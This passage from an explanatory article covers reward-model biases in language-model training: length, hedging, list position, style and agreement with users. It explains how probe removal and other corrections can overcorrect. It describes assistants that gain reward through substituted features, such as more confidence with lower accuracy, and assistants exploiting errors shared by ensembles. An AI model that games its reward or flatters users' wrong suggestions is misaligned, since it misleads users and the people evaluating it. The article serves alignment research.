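Best-of-n selection also revealed a weakness in an earlier method by Zeyu Huang and others, which adjusts scores for length across all prompts together. On general prompts, the method reduced the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. Removing the probe reduced it to 0.04. A builder who plans to use best-of-n should therefore measure length bias within each prompt.

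### Hedging, position and style

All five models penalised uncertainty. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" lowered the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong answer by an average of 22.6 points. Removing an uncertainty probe almost eliminated this penalty. Afterwards, the models still preferred a direct answer to a hedged one on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, but mostly preferred the hedged one where they had not.

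Every model also favoured some positions in a list of options. On multiple-choice mathematics, DeBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.7 points across positions of the correct option, and removing a probe reduced this to 4.3. The same correction had little effect on two of the Skywork models, where the standard deviation went from 17.2 to 16.0 and from 7.6 to 7.7.

The five models' rewards correlated weakly with how closely an answer's wording matched the typical style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, but reached 0.37 between the smallest Skywork model and the style of Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers expect no single direction to remove this preference, because style is mixed up with content and varies with the prompt.

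### Why agreement resists the same treatment

To test for sycophancy, *One Bias After Another* used only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. The researchers then added a suggestion from the user. The models favoured wrong suggestions between 24% (Skywork Qwen3 8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time, and correct ones between 60% and almost 100% of the time.

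Removing an agreement probe didn't solve this problem. On one set of varied reasoning tasks, removing it reduced the Skywork Qwen3 8B model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had originally answered incorrectly, its agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics, removing the probe raised the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowered its agreement with correct ones from 96.3% to 27.6%.

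The models' internal states help explain this. A linear classifier could barely distinguish justified from unjustified agreement in DeBERTa, and did only moderately well in the other models. If a model represents both in nearly the same way, subtracting one also removes the other.

A better remedy is to collect comparisons where the user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, labeled by people who have checked the facts.

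### Overcorrection

The main hazard in all of these corrections is that they go too far. The five comparisons show how this can happen even when the builder chooses a reasonable-sounding target. Suppose a builder starts with "prefer correct". Its scores have a correlation of 0.80 with length across the ten answers, because the correct ones happened to be longer. To bring the correlation down to zero, the builder has to subtract about 0.021 points per word:

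reward = 2 · correct − 0.021 · words

This function still ranks all five pairs correctly. But every 60 extra words now lower the score by 1.27 points, so a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one that is 100 words longer. The original function had no length bias, and the correction created one. Zero correlation is the right target only if length is unrelated to quality in the data.

The newer models in the mathematics test, trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, behaved similarly. When the correct answer was short, they chose the wrong answer in 15% to 25% of pairs. When the correct answer was padded to make it long, they chose the short, wrong one in 29% to 44%. The evidence that curation caused this increase in errors is indirect, since the study had no matching models trained without it, and the padded answers may have had other faults.

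A correction can also replace one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama assistant on a Skywork reward model's scores, subtracting 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the assistant also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor trivia accuracy changed. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, because the assistant gains reward from another feature when it can no longer gain it from length. Shorter answers also have less room for caveats and reasoning, which may account for some of the change.

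Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a substituted bias and an overcorrection can get the same scores on a fixed test set, even if the tester knows everyone's true preferences for the answers in it. This can happen because reinforcement learning leads the assistant to write answers unlike those in the test set, and the three outcomes may differ only on those new answers. They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out both a substituted bias and an overcorrection.

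They recommend testing the corrected reward with at least two assistants, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers. This takes more work than running a benchmark, but a builder who intends to train an assistant anyway can try best-of-n first with little extra work. If the answers become shorter but more confident and less accurate, the correction has failed, even if the benchmark score improved.

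### When people do value the feature

A builder who removes a feature assumes that it never matters, which is often wrong. Suppose 60 extra words raise a response's value by 1 point when a user asks for a detailed explanation and lower it by 1 point when the user asks for a quick answer. If both requests are equally common, the average effect of the extra words is zero. A model with no length feature would match that average but misjudge the effect of length on both kinds of request.

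The confidence tests in *One Bias After Another* show the same problem in real models. The researchers added a "low", "medium" or "high" confidence label to each answer and measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether it had chosen the correct answer. In the Skywork Qwen3 8B model, where confidence was mostly a bias, fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In the Skywork Llama model, where confidence was mostly useful information, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal (α = 0.5) left it at 0.35.

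The choice of features therefore needs as much care as the choice of method. In PRISM, GPT-4o rated creativity and helpfulness as well as sycophancy. Penalizing the correlation between reward and helpfulness would discourage a quality that most builders want to reward.

One solution is to apply the correction only where the feature is clearly irrelevant. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) gives an example from training reasoning models on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers produced shorter answers and higher accuracy than rewarding it in all answers. When wrong answers also earned the brevity reward, a short wrong answer could score about as well as a long correct one.

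Most questions people ask a general assistant cannot be checked automatically. For these, a builder can define the target this way: long and short versions of an answer should get equal scores when they meet the user's request equally well. Labellers then have to judge what each request calls for, and the training data needs to include requests for both brief and detailed answers.

### Keeping several reward functions in play

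Sometimes the builder can't tell which reward function is right and can't get the evidence to decide before the system has to act. Training a single reward model hides this uncertainty.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, preserves it. The method treats a reward function that a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. It assumes that

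P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β · V)

where V is the amount of true reward that a system earns in the training environment when it follows the written one. In their main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. Lava never appeared in training, so the written reward would have worked equally well whether the designer hated lava or didn't mind it. The robot therefore keeps both possibilities and chooses a route that is acceptable in the worst plausible case, which means going around. The experiments used small simulated worlds.

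The same reasoning works for rewards learned from comparisons. After the five comparisons, "prefer correct" and "prefer long" are equally good explanations if they started out equally likely. On the sixth question, they score the answers like this:

| Answer | "Prefer correct" | "Prefer long" | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra, 40 words | 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Sydney, 100 words | 0 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0 |

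The averages tie, but the Canberra answer has the better worst case. This result depends on an arbitrary choice, because adding 5 to every score under "prefer correct" would give the Sydney answer the better worst case without changing any of that function's predictions. The builder therefore has to measure both functions from a common reference point, such as the score of the starting model's usual answer. Another drawback is that a cautious system would pad its correct answers in case people like length, since a 100-word answer that names Canberra scores at least as well as either answer under both functions.

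Language-model builders more often use an ensemble, which is a set of reward models trained separately. The system can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If each of k models has errors with variance s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average's error = s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

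With five models and independent errors, the typical error falls by 55%. If ρ is 0.8, it falls by only 8%, and even an unlimited number of models would reduce it by only 11%.

In experiments from *Helping or Herding?* (2023), ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs, but assistants could still exploit errors that all the members shared. If five models have all learned to reward length, they will agree that the longer Sydney answer is better, so their agreement is weak evidence. It is better to use base models from different families, although members trained on the same labels will still be exposed to the same gaps in the data.

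Disagreement within an ensemble, like disagreement between reward models built on different base models, shows which questions to put to labellers. A single choice of the Canberra answer would raise the probability of "prefer correct" from 50% to 88%, and a second would raise it to 98%. These two labels would settle a question that five thousand more of the original comparisons could not. If the right answer depends on the user, the assistant can ask whether they want a short answer or a detailed one. Asking labellers is much less useful when they can't see the difference that matters, such as a misplaced decimal point in a medicine's dose.

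| Default that failed | Remedy | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers saw everything and considered every option | Record what they saw, and show them what they missed | Slower labelling; their beliefs remain partly a guess |
| Every kind of feedback is equally reliable | Estimate β from questions with known answers | Extra questions; easy ones may overstate reliability |
| Anything that consistently sways labellers is a preference | Have people check the facts and judge again | Expert time; the builder must decide what counts as a mistake |
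| One reward function fits everyone | Keep labeller identifiers and model groups or a spread | More data per person; a decision about how to weigh groups |
| A feature that accompanies quality is what people value | Add diagnostic comparisons | New labels |
| A measurable shortcut deserves reward | Penalise it during training with DIR or PRISM | Bias labels or scorers; overcorrection |
| Surface presentation shows quality | Reweight pairs with DynaCF | Editing rules; lost evidence where form matters |
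| Length, directness or list position deserves reward, in a finished model | Remove a probe | A small set of examples; some lost accuracy and useful information |
| Agreeing with the user is good | Collect fact-checked pairs in which the user is right and wrong | Expert labels; no cheap fix for a finished model |
| The base model's values fill gaps in the labels | Train on several base models and ask labellers where they disagree | Several training runs; shared errors |
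| The learned reward holds in new situations | Keep several reward functions and act cautiously | Overcautious behaviour; a reference point to choose |
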